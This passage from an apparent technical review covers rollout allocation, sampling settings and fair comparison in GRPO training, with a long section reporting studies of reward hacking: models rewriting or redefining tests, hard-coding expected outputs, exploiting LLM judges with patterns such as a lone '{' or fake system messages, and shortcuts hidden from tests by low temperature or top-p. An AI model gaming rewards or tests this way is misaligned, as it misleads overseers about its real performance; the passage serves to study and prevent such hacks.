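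*DAPO* discards uniform groups during training and samples more prompts until the batch is full. When Liao and colleagues trained a 1.5B model this way, its average pass@1 was 45.5%, compared with 51.2% for ordinary GRPO. They suggest that the weak starting model needed many rounds of sampling for each update, so it learned from less of its data.

Their own method keeps the total number of rollouts fixed and moves some from easy prompts to hard ones.

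1. After each pass through the training set, rank all prompts from the highest average reward to the lowest. Divide each prompt's rank by the number of prompts to get its difficulty k, which is close to 0 for the easiest prompt and 1 for the hardest.
2. For a batch of B prompts with a default group size of G, set the total to B × G rollouts.
3. Give every prompt the minimum, G_min.
4. Divide the remaining rollouts in proportion to k, rounding down.
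5. Hand out whatever the rounding left over, starting with the hardest prompt and giving no prompt more than G_max.

The minimum and maximum both start at 8, so the first pass is ordinary GRPO. The range widens to 6 to 10 for the second pass and 4 to 12 for the third, when the ranking is based on more evidence.

For example, four prompts with difficulties of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the third pass share 32 rollouts. Each prompt first gets the minimum of 4, which uses 16. Dividing the other 16 in proportion to difficulty gives 1.6, 3.2, 4.8 and 6.4, which round down to 1, 3, 4 and 6. The remaining two rollouts go to the hardest prompt, so the final group sizes are 5, 7, 8 and 12. The published algorithm checks the maximum group size only in its last step, so step 4 can give a single hard prompt in an easy batch more rollouts than the maximum unless the code checks there too.

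This allocation shifts learning toward hard problems, but it doesn't necessarily produce more mixed groups. If the success rates of the four prompts are 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05, equal groups of eight give 2.72 mixed groups on average and the uneven groups give 2.67. The hardest prompt's chance of a mixed group rises from 34% to 46%, but the easiest prompt's falls from 57% to 41%.

Liao and colleagues combined uneven allocation with their entropy-based temperature schedule. On the 1.5B model, this reached an average pass@1 of 52.5% and pass@16 of 82.2%, about 0.6 and 1.5 points more than the schedule alone. On the 7B model, the gains were 0.9 and 1.6 points. These gains are small, but the larger improvement in pass@16 would be expected if the extra rollouts helped the model keep or find solutions to hard problems.

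*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaRoll-GRPO, which chooses the next prompt after every rollout instead of fixing each group's size before sampling begins. The method tracks the number of attempts and successes for each prompt in the batch and keeps an estimate of the prompt's success rate. A policy computed before training then picks the prompt for which another rollout is most useful. The measure of usefulness can be, for example, the number of prompts with at least one success or the lowest reward variance in the batch.

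Deciding one rollout at a time can save a lot of sampling. On average, a prompt needs

1 + q/(1 − q) + (1 − q)/q

rollouts before it has both a success and a failure. That is 3.2 rollouts at a success rate of 0.6 and 20 at 0.05, so a fixed group of eight is usually too large for the first prompt and too small for the second. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues found that a 3B Llama model needed at least eight attempts to solve more than 28% of the MATH training problems for the first time. They report better training than with equal groups across several datasets and models.

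Sequential sampling probably makes it harder to generate rollouts in parallel, because the trainer must wait for each result before choosing the next prompt. It can also bias the group average. If a trainer stopped sampling a prompt at its first success, a true success rate of 5% would be estimated at 16% on average. AdaRoll-GRPO uses a different rule, but its group sizes also depend on the rewards just observed. Setting group sizes from earlier passes, as Liao and colleagues do, avoids both problems but makes the allocation less precise.

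## How sampling settings affect the discovery of reward hacks

A model learns a reward hack the same way it learns a correct method. A rollout has to contain the hack by chance, and that rollout has to score better than the rest of its group.

### How a hack appears and spreads

Suppose one in 1,000 of a coding model's responses rewrites the tests instead of solving the problem. A step of 2,048 rollouts has an 87% chance (1 − 0.999^2048) of containing at least one such response. A step of 256 rollouts has only a 23% chance, but ten of those steps together have a 92% chance, so a hack this common turns up early in almost any run. If the rate were one in a million, there would be a 36% chance that the hack never appeared in 500 steps of 2,048 rollouts.

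If each step samples 2,048 responses in total, the hack appears about twice per step, whether the batch has eight responses to each of 256 prompts or 64 responses to each of 32. Group size does change how strongly the update reinforces the hack, as it does for any response that is the only success in its group.

This assumes the hack is equally likely on every prompt. If it works on only one prompt in 100 and the model tries it there 10% of the time, the overall rate is still one in 1,000. A step with 256 prompts contains the hack with probability 0.77, and a step with 32 prompts with probability 0.27. With the larger groups, fewer steps contain the hack, but those that do usually contain it several times.

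Correct responses in the same group weaken the reinforcement of a hack. If a fraction q of the group earns reward, each rewarded response has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q). In a group of eight, a hack's advantage falls from +2.65 when it is the only rewarded response to +0.58 when five correct solutions are also rewarded.

We can apply the logit formula from Yao and colleagues to whole behaviours instead of tokens to estimate how strongly, on average, training reinforces a solution relative to a hack. If a model solves a prompt 5% of the time and hacks it 0.1% of the time, training initially reinforces the solution 50 times as strongly. If the model solves the prompt only 0.01% of the time and still hacks it 0.1% of the time, training initially reinforces the hack ten times as strongly.

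A habit can also become more common without increasing reward, because every token in a successful rollout gets the same advantage. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

Once a hack is common, very few samples are enough to make it dominant. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes GRPO runs with only 320 responses each, from 20 rounds of two prompts with eight responses per prompt. Hacks rose from 56.2% to 97.8% of the responses that the verifier accepted, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Cutting the number of rollouts at that stage would probably be too late to prevent the hack from spreading.

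### How rare a hack can be

Some models rarely produce a hack that training can reinforce. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which uses about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. EleutherAI suspects that these models don't carry a tendency to hack from one problem to the next, though too few sampled hacks would also explain the slow learning.

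Earlier training can supply hacks that are missing from a model's own samples. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on arithmetic puzzles where a model could find the right expression or tamper with the test files. Only two learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. The team then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which were hacks. After that, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B learned to hack in over 80% of their responses, while Llama-3.1-8B still almost never did. In another test with 2,000 examples, three smaller models began hacking earlier when hacks made up 10% or 20% of the data than when they made up 5%.

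Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measures the effect of rarity more directly. A 1B Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using a particular word.

| Rewarded word | Share of responses before training | Steps until half the responses contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
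| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that rarity delays the learning of a hack but that no level of rarity prevents it. The shares in the table match counts of 50, 10, 3, 2 and 1 in 640 responses, so the lowest ones may be based on only a few examples. The conclusion also can't hold for hacks that never appear during training. In 100 steps of 128 responses each, a hack with a rate of one in 100,000 responses has only a 12% chance of appearing at all.

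### Group size and prompt order in coding runs

The largest public set of runs on this question comes from Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6B and 4B on programming problems from the site LeetCode, for a total of 325 runs and more than 19 million rollouts. Each environment had one of two loopholes:

- In 305 runs, the prompt mentioned a test function without showing it. A model could define its own version, and passing that version earned the full reward.
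- In 20 runs, the prompt showed a few example tests, and code that passed only those earned the full reward. A model could hard-code the expected outputs.

Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. In the first environment, they also count a working solution as a hack if it comes with a test function that is too lenient, so fewer than half of the rollouts may fail the task at onset.

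Deng and colleagues found that sampling more rollouts per prompt could make reward hacking begin earlier. Their main comparison covers 16, 32 and 64 rollouts on the 4B model, with ten runs for each recipe. They attribute the earlier onset to a greater chance of sampling a rare hack.

Stronger reinforcement probably also contributes. Going from 16 to 64 rollouts for the same prompts produces a rare hack four times as often, but each lone success counts about half as much in the group average, so the expected update toward the hack roughly doubles.

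The experiment doesn't separate the effect of group size from the effect of sampling more responses. Each step used 16 prompts, so the number of rollouts per step rose from 256 to 1,024 along with the group size. Onset is also measured in steps, so a run with 64 rollouts per prompt that reaches onset in half as many steps as a run with 16 has sampled twice as many responses by then. Nobody appears to have tested how group size affects hacking when the total number of rollouts is held constant.

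Repeated runs of the same recipe also differed a lot (see the section on fair comparisons). The median onset of five runs differed from the median of the other five by an average of 40% with 32 rollouts per prompt and 22% with 64. A team that compared one run of each size could easily get the order wrong.

Runs that started with easy prompts also began reward hacking earlier than runs with many of the other prompt orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates hard prompts late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks the model has already found.

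A model's starting rate of hacking did not determine how soon it reached the onset threshold. One model hacked more often than another before training but took substantially longer to reach the threshold. Initial frequency also did not reliably predict which behaviour would spread. In the environment with visible examples, wrong solutions that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first and obvious hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated.

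To predict when reward hacking begins, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that gives each prompt a probability of a correct response, a hack or anything else. It repeatedly samples responses and updates these probabilities using rules fitted to earlier training runs, including how a rewarded hack affects other prompts. Fitted only to ten runs of the 0.6B model, the simulator predicted the median onset of hacking for eight recipes for the 4B model with an average error of 11.3%. Estimating the median onset from five real runs of each recipe gave an error of 23.5%.

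The team then used the simulator to choose four prompt orders. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones, and accuracy without hacking before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Choosing the prompt order can therefore delay hacking considerably without reducing the group size.

Results from one recipe suggest that the learning rate may matter at least as much. For the recipe with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 7 × 10⁻⁵, the simulator and the five real runs both had an error of zero. Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset when a run never reaches the threshold, so most likely hardly any of these runs reached it.

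### Predicting which flaw a model exploits

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) ask which of several available hacks a model exploits first. They trained a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model on maths problems, with another language model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer, and the study covers 14 such patterns.

Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the model produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it, then combined the two into an exposure score:

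exposure = rollouts per step × share of responses with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

This is the expected number of rewarded hacks in the first step. Every run had 256 rollouts per step, eight for each of 32 prompts.

Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 responses contained one of these patterns, and runs that started from a model without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The team therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, with some replaced by hacks.

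Of the 36 main runs, 24 used four judges on hard and easy problems, nine used three other judges on hard problems, and three were controls without planted patterns. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted test responses had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 runs. The pattern exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in six and the highest frequency in two.

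Six additional runs, each with only two planted patterns, separated the factors more clearly. The table shows two of these runs, both with the same judge.

| Run | Pattern | Share of responses | Accepted by the judge | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim that advanced algorithms confirm the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes, at step 60 |
| A | Claim that a theorem proves the answer | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
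| B | Claim that a theorem proves the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes, at step 60 |
| B | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure came first. Predicting from the acceptance rate alone would have given the wrong pattern in run A, as would predicting from frequency alone in run B.

Exposure also predicted how soon the model exploited a pattern. Across the 12 main runs, doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became common. Before a pattern became common, the model had usually produced between 234 and 804 rewarded copies of it.

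These results are compatible with SimHack's finding about starting rates. Lyu and colleagues compared patterns that competed within one run, with the same model, prompts and learning rate. Deng and colleagues compared different models, which can learn from the same reward at different speeds.

A judge's general accuracy poorly predicted whether the model being trained would exploit it. One judge scored 97.9% on ordinary answers, but the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. That judge's base model scored 93.3% but accepted the planted patterns less often, and the model being trained exploited it in one of three runs.

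The predictions failed in several ways:

- One run with a top exposure of 2.74 showed no exploitation.
- In four runs, the team blocked one pattern by rule and predicted which other would win. One prediction was wrong. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% it accepted of the model's ordinary responses, so the pattern had almost no advantage over them.
- In the six runs with two planted patterns, exploitation came at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, though still within the predicted range.
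- Exposure did not predict later takeovers. In three of those six runs, a second pattern with a starting exposure of only 0.89 to 1.46 eventually replaced the first. The judge accepted it more often, which gave it an advantage once the first pattern filled most of each group.

These results all come from one small model and patterns that the researchers planted. A larger model may find hacks that nobody thought to measure.

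### Why hard prompts favour hacks

In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the model exploited a judge only on hard problems, which it had originally solved in one or two of eight attempts. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, the model exploited the judge in the run on hard problems but not in the run on easy ones. No pair showed the reverse.

The judges accepted planted patterns equally often on the hard and easy problem sets, but vulnerable judges initially accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard problems and almost two-thirds of those to easy ones. A rewarded hack therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages would still differ by about a factor of two. The two sets also came from different sources, which may explain part of the difference.

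Prime Intellect found that the difficulty of the intended task could change how quickly the model hacked the reward. The 1B model wrote short texts under rules about length and wording, with a hidden reward for using the word "silver".

| Reward for the intended task | How it developed | Steps until half of the hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the text passes every check | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
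| For passing the easiest check | At the maximum from the start | 47 |
| For passing any one check | At the maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Hacking was slowest when the model could still improve at the intended task. Once the model has mastered that task, every response earns the same reward for it, and only the hidden reward differs between responses. This applies when a hack earns extra reward. When a hack earns the same reward as a correct answer, as in the LeetCode runs, it has no advantage on prompts that the model always solves.

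*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports a related pattern in already trained models working with software tools. Models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. The study didn't train any models, so it can't show that difficulty during training caused the shortcuts.

The previous section recommended large groups for hard prompts, those with a success rate between 1% and 10%. Few correct responses compete with a hack on these prompts, so a team that enlarges its groups to learn from them has more reason to check first how those prompts are scored.

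### Temperature, truncation and the length limit

No public experiment appears to vary the training temperature, truncation or length limit while holding everything else fixed and measure the effect on reward hacking. Lyu and colleagues used exact sampling throughout, and Deng and colleagues list only a temperature of 0.7 with top-p 0.95. Both studies limited responses to 1,536 tokens. The rest of this subsection is inference from how the settings work.

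A higher temperature should make a hack more frequent if it depends on unlikely tokens, but makes it less frequent if it is already the model's most likely response. Khalifa and colleagues saw this decrease after training, when their 7B model hacked in 96.3% of responses at temperature 0 and 85.0% at temperature 1.

A temperature high enough to disrupt long reasoning could also favour short hacks, even if it didn't make them more frequent. A hack such as a lone "{" takes one unlikely token, while a proof may need thousands of tokens without a serious mistake. At the error rate assumed earlier, 1 in 10,000 tokens, a third of 4,000-token solutions would fail, compared with only 0.1% of ten-token hacks.

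Truncation can block a hack. If "{" has a probability of 0.1% as the first token and more likely tokens already hold 95%, top-p 0.95 never samples it. But truncation doesn't reduce the model's tendency to produce the hack, and it also blocks unusual correct solutions. It doesn't stop hacks made of ordinary tokens either, since hacking still became dominant in the LeetCode runs, which used top-p 0.95. Those runs used the verl framework, which doesn't correct for truncation by default, so drift between sampler and learner may also have affected them.

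A low length limit probably strengthens the reinforcement of short hacks by cutting off longer correct solutions. Suppose a group of eight contains three correct solutions, one hack and four wrong answers. Each rewarded response has an advantage of +1. If the three correct solutions reach the limit and count as failures, the hack's advantage rises to +2.65. If the trainer instead masks those solutions and excludes them from the group average, it rises to +2.

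Many known hacks are short. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, responses became shorter when a planted pattern took over. In one of Thaman's tasks, OpenAI's o3 copied the answers from a file meant for the grader, which took two tool calls instead of about eight. But an agent may need many steps to find such a file, so a higher limit could also expose new hacks. The effect of the limit depends on whether finding the hack takes longer than solving the task.

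### Whether fewer rollouts would be safer

Training with small groups, which SimHack's result might suggest as a way to avoid hacks, also reduces the number of correct solutions the model finds. For example, if a model solves a hard prompt in 2% of attempts and hacks it in 0.5%, a smaller group is less likely to include either a solution or a hack.

| | Group of 8 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a correct solution | 15% | 73% |
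| Contains a hack | 4% | 27% |
| Share of groups with a hack that contain no correct solution | 87% | 28% |

Increasing the group size from eight to 64 makes finding the hack seven times as likely and finding a correct solution five times as likely, so the objection has some merit. But when a group of 64 contains the hack, it usually also contains a correct solution that gets the same advantage, while in a group of eight the hack is usually the only kind of response that earns reward.

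Smaller groups don't change which behaviour gets more reinforcement on average. The model produces four correct solutions for every hack at either group size, so the expected reinforcement favours the correct solution by about four to one. But with few samples, chance has more influence, and an early run of hacks can determine which behaviour the model learns. Yao and colleagues likewise found in a small simulation that more samples made learning more stable without changing its general course.

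Tan and colleagues found that models trained with small groups also learn less from each problem. If a team using groups of eight needs more steps to reach the same accuracy, the hack has more steps in which to appear. Reducing the group size makes sense as a way to delay a hack when the scoring has a known flaw that can't be fixed soon, but the evidence doesn't support it as a general safeguard.

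Sampling more before training is more useful. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 responses per set of problems from each starting model, about 5% of the number in a full run. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 responses, its rate is probably below 0.075%. A team can run its reward on such a sample, then read the rewarded responses or apply a stricter check to them. It can then decide which flaws to fix first by multiplying each hack's frequency by its acceptance rate.

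The audit has to be repeated after each fix, and again during training as the model's responses change. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had dominated a run and repeated the training, another pattern became dominant, with a delay of only 10 steps in one case and 20 in the other.

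## Comparing settings fairly

Changing one sampling setting usually changes other quantities too. With the same prompts, larger groups mean more sampling and a bigger batch. A longer response length limit means more tokens per step. A different temperature changes the length of responses, the number that reach the limit and the logged entropy. To attribute a result to the setting itself, a team has to hold these other quantities fixed or at least measure them.

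### Matching budgets

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the sampling budget of a run as

C = B × G × M

where B is the number of prompts per update, G the group size and M the number of updates. If G changes, at least one of the other three has to change too. Suppose a team trains with groups of eight and wants to test groups of 32.

| Design | Prompts per update | Rollouts per update | Updates | Total rollouts |
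|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 8 | 64 | 512 | 200 | 102,400 |
| Groups of 32, same prompts and updates | 64 | 2,048 | 200 | 409,600 |
| Groups of 32, same prompts and total | 64 | 2,048 | 50 | 102,400 |
| Groups of 32, same rollouts per update | 16 | 512 | 200 | 102,400 |

Keeping the prompts and updates fixed, as in *SimHack*, gives the larger groups four times as much sampling.

It is fairer to keep the total number of rollouts fixed by making fewer updates when groups are larger, but the best group size then depends on that total. Cheng and colleagues compared group sizes this way, with 32 prompts per update. Models trained with small groups improved quickly and then levelled off, while those trained with larger groups kept improving for longer. A team that stops training early will therefore tend to prefer small groups.

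In *Prism-GRPO*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 512 rollouts per update while testing groups of 8, 16 and 32. They trained a model that controls a robot, but the design works equally well for language models. The one remaining confounder is that each update covers fewer prompts when groups are larger. Cheng and colleagues found that the number of prompts per update made little difference within a moderate range, but the smallest number they tried was 32. Comparing 128 prompts with eight rollouts each against 32 prompts with 32 rollouts each would stay within that range.

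Fixing the rollouts per update also avoids a problem with the learning rate. At 8,192 rollouts per update, Cheng and colleagues got the best results by raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. If the batch grows with the groups, a team comparing settings must either change the learning rate too or risk using one that suits only one of the settings.

A fair comparison also has to account for discarded groups. If the trainer replaces uniform groups, as in *DAPO*, filling a batch of 512 at a success rate of 10% takes about 900 rollouts with groups of eight and 1,490 with groups of four. Two runs with equal batches can therefore need very different numbers of rollouts, so *Prism-GRPO* counts every rollout, including the discarded ones.

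A fair comparison of length limits has to account for tokens as well as rollouts. Tan and colleagues estimate the compute for one update as 6 × N × T operations, where N is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens processed. If a higher limit doubles the average response from 3,000 to 6,000 tokens, each update takes about twice as much compute, so 100 updates at the higher limit use about as much as 200 at the lower one. Generating the longer responses takes further compute.

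The number of tokens a run will use is hard to predict, because response length changes during training. A team can set the budget in rollouts, log the tokens used, and then compare settings both at equal rollouts and at equal tokens. If a setting performs better only at equal rollouts, its advantage may come from the extra tokens.

### Measuring every arm the same way

Sampling temperature changes the measured entropy before the model has learned anything. In *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, the 7B model's entropy over the first five steps was about 0.27 nats at a sampling temperature of 0.8 and 0.63 at 1.0, with the learner at temperature 1 in both cases. This is probably because cooler sampling produces more predictable text, so the learner's predictions have lower entropy at each position.

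Computing entropy at a common temperature is therefore not enough to make two arms comparable. A team can save a few hundred responses before training and compute every checkpoint's entropy on them. These responses will become less typical of the model's output as training goes on, so it helps to also measure entropy on a fresh sample from each checkpoint, drawn at one common temperature.

Accuracy tests need the same decoding settings for every model, including temperature, truncation, length limit and number of attempts. If one model is trained and tested at temperature 1.2 and another at 1.0, the difference in their scores mixes the effects of training and test temperature. Tan and colleagues trained at 1.0 and tested every model at 0.7. *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* tested all its runs with greedy decoding, which always picks the top token.

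The test also has to be large enough. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500.

*DyJR* (2026) warns that choosing each run's best checkpoint inflates scores. *Prism-GRPO* reports five ordinary GRPO runs whose best success rates ranged from 60.6% to 64.8% and averaged 63.6%. These occurred at different steps, between 29 and 49, so the average at any single step was lower. Comparing one method's best checkpoints with another's average at a fixed step would favour the first even if the methods were equally good.

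### Why short trials mislead

The better temperature can look worse early in training. In Skywork's comparison, the run at 1.0 started behind the run at 0.6 but finished ahead. Zhuang and colleagues warn that the ranking of temperatures can flip during training and that early differences are often negligible. A ranking based on a few dozen steps may therefore reflect only noise.

Even a longer trial can end before a run collapses. In *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, three 1.5B runs at a temperature of 1 still had 80–81% accuracy around step 170 but collapsed by step 190 (see the section on consistency between sampler and learner). A team that stopped at step 150 would therefore have approved the setting.

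The study also extrapolated the growth of the gap between learner and sampler over steps 20 to 60, but this didn't predict which runs would later fail. Getting through the first refresh didn't guarantee stability, since one cooled 7B run did so at step 144 but became unstable from step 230.

Stable runs are easier to forecast. Tan and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 30% of each model's training steps, and it closely matched the rest. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that such forecasts were highly reliable in maths up to twice the compute used for the fit, but less so in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues start their fits only after about 1,500 GPU-hours, because including the earliest part of training makes them less stable.

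For maths, half of the planned run is a reasonable minimum length for a trial. A curve fitted to stable training steps cannot rule out a later collapse, so the full run still needs monitoring.

### Why single runs mislead

Two runs with identical settings can produce different results because of chance, such as in the order of prompts or the tokens sampled. Researchers usually control part of this randomness with a seed, a number that initialises the random choices. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the seed and found that the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that papers usually report. Adding test questions reduces the uncertainty about one trained model's performance but doesn't measure how much results vary between runs.

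*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares ordinary GRPO with a variant called Cue-GRPO, using three seeds and AIME problems.

| Seed | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, Cue-GRPO | Pass@256, GRPO | Pass@256, Cue-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| 42 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 44.4 | 46.7 |

Which method wins on pass@1 depends on the seed. On pass@256, Cue-GRPO beats GRPO whenever both use the same seed, but GRPO with seed 42 beats Cue-GRPO with either of the other two seeds. A team that ran each method once, on different seeds, could have reached the wrong conclusion.

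Rare behaviours vary even more between seeds. In *Prism-GRPO*, some robots learned to push a pot toward a can instead of placing the can beside the pot, and the success check accepted this. Over five seeds of ordinary GRPO, between 0.7% and 7.0% of successes used this shortcut. For another method, the range was 0.6% to 20.0%.

Even five runs can be too few. In *SimHack*, five-run estimates of hacking onset were off by about 24% on average, and by 45% for one recipe. Two sets of five runs also ranked the eight recipes differently, with a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means perfect agreement.

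The number of runs needed depends on the variation between seeds. If s is the standard deviation between seeds and d the true difference between two arms, the standard formula for the number of runs per arm is

n ≈ 15.7 × (s / d)²

If scores vary between runs of the same setting with a standard deviation of five points, detecting a five-point gain takes about 16 runs per setting, a three-point gain about 44 and a two-point gain about 98. These numbers of runs give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

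Many models vary less than that. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation over three repeats was about 1.5 points for the 7B Qwen2.5 base model and 4.2 points for the 70B Llama model. Detecting a two-point gain would take about nine runs per setting for the Qwen model and 70 for the Llama model.

Using the same seeds in both arms can reduce this number. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a new method beat GRPO on a 1.5B model by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on three shared seeds. The standard deviation of these differences is 0.17 points, whereas independent runs with the same spread would give about 0.76. In the Cue-GRPO table, pairing sharpens the comparison on pass@256 but not on pass@1. A shared seed also doesn't make runs identical. In *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, one cooled run dropped at step 280, but a repeat with the same data seed did not.

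### A worked plan

Suppose a team is preparing a 600-step run of a 1.5B maths model and wants to choose between temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2. It trains the model for 300 steps at each temperature, repeating this with five seeds. Each seed produces the same prompt order at both temperatures. The sampler uses no truncation, the learner applies the same temperature as the sampler, and all other settings are identical. In *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, a 300-step run of a model this size took about 3.2 hours on four GPUs, with 128 rollouts per step and a 512-token limit. Ten such runs would take about 32 hours, or more with longer responses.

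The team defines failure before it starts, so that it can't adjust the definition to suit the results. It can borrow the study's criteria:

- Degradation begins at the first test after step 30 where accuracy is at least 10 points below its previous maximum.
- The degradation is severe if the drop reaches 15 points.
- It is temporary if accuracy returns to within five points of the maximum within 20 steps.

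These thresholds suit a large test. A score near 80% has a standard error of about one point on the study's 1,319 problems. With only 30 problems and one attempt each, the standard error can reach nine points, so chance alone could often trigger the first criterion. The team keeps failed runs in the results and doesn't replace them with new seeds.

During training, the team logs the following for both arms.

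| Quantity | How to measure it | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | On the same saved text for all checkpoints | Whether the model itself has become more or less certain |
| Cut-off rate | Share of rollouts that reach the length limit | Whether one arm loses reward by running out of room |
| Repetition | Loops per thousand rollouts | Whether long responses contain useful reasoning |
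| Groups with no signal | Share with uniform rewards, split into all correct and all wrong | Whether prompts have become too easy or too hard |
| Hacking rate | A stricter check on an equal number of rewarded responses per arm | Whether higher reward reflects better answers |
| Tokens | Total generated, including discarded rollouts | Whether the arms had equal budgets |

The main outcome is each run's average accuracy over the last five tests, with the same decoding for both arms. For each seed, the team subtracts the result at 1.0 from the result at 1.2. It counts the two settings as different only if the 95% interval for the average of the five differences excludes zero. The interval is the average plus or minus 2.78 × SD / √5, where SD is the standard deviation of the five differences.

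For example, if five seeds give differences of +2.1, +0.4, +1.6, −0.3 and +1.7 points, the average is +1.1, with an interval from −0.2 to +2.4. The result is inconclusive, even though the 1.2 setting scored higher on four of the five seeds. With this much variation, the team would need about ten pairs of runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of one point. It should decide beforehand whether to add seeds after an inconclusive result, because adding them until one setting wins makes a false positive more likely.

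Failed runs need a separate rule for comparison. If three of the ten runs fail and temperature has no effect on failures, all three will fall in the same arm about one time in six, so three failures against none would justify more runs. With four failures, the chance drops to about one in 21, so four against none would be good evidence that one temperature is less stable.

To test group sizes instead, the team could compare 128 prompts with eight rollouts each and 32 prompts with 32 each, so that both arms have 1,024 rollouts per update. Groups whose rollouts all get the same reward provide no signal, and their share depends on group size even if the models are equally good. At a success rate of 10%, 43% of groups of eight have uniform rewards, compared with 3% of groups of 32. The team should therefore compare success rates on a fixed set of prompts, and treat a lower share of uniform groups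 as a result of the design. If the team is measuring when hacking begins, a 20% shift in the median of five runs is too small to count as a difference, given the errors in *SimHack*.

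## Testing the model under the settings it will be used with

Developers often train a model at a temperature of 1 or higher without truncation, then recommend a lower temperature and truncated sampling to its users. The length limit often changes too. The same weights can therefore behave differently in use than in training. *DoubtLess* (2026) lists the recommended settings for Qwen3's thinking mode as a temperature of 0.6, top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level maths, follows the providers' advice and tests the Gemini, GPT and GPT-OSS models at a temperature of 1.0 and all others at 0.6.

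### A shortcut that a test can miss

Suppose a coding model reaches a point where it can continue in only two ways. At a temperature of 1, it starts a proper solution 97% of the time and a shortcut that games the tests 3% of the time. At 0.6, the shortcut's probability is

0.03^(1/0.6) / (0.03^(1/0.6) + 0.97^(1/0.6)) = 0.003

With top-p 0.95 the shortcut never appears, because the other token alone holds more than 95% of the probability.

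| Sampling settings | Shortcuts per response | Chance of seeing one in 200 test responses | Expected number in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | 3% | 99.8% | 30,000 |
| T = 0.6, no truncation | 0.3% | 46% | 3,000 |
| Either temperature with top-p 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test that uses top-p and finds no shortcut is accurate for people who use top-p. But the tendency to take the shortcut is still in the weights, and anyone who runs the model at a temperature of 1 without truncation will see it in 3% of responses.

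Top-p doesn't reliably block rare tokens. If the main continuation had a probability of 90%, the shortcut 3% and seven other tokens 1% each, top-p 0.95 would keep the shortcut and raise its probability to 3.2%. Temperature also affects which tokens top-p keeps, as in the three-token example from the first section, because samplers apply temperature before top-p.

A low temperature hides only behaviours that are less likely than the alternatives. If a token has a 60% chance at temperature 1 and there is only one alternative, its chance rises to 66% at temperature 0.6 and to 100% under greedy decoding. This is why the model Khalifa and colleagues trained hacked more often at temperature 0 than at temperature 1.

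The same arithmetic applies during training. If all 1,024 rollouts in a step reach the fork, about 31 take the shortcut at a temperature of 1, about three at 0.6, and none with top-p 0.95. Even if the reward function detects every shortcut, training at 0.6 penalises it about a tenth as often as training at 1, and training with top-p 0.95 never penalises it directly.

Correcting the learner for truncation doesn't solve this problem. Wang and colleagues point out that renormalising the learner's probabilities gives an unbiased update for the truncated distribution. The update therefore improves the model's behaviour with truncation on. A team that trains this way should recommend the same truncation to users, and also test the model without it to see how it behaves for users who don't follow the recommendation.

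### How much test scores depend on the settings

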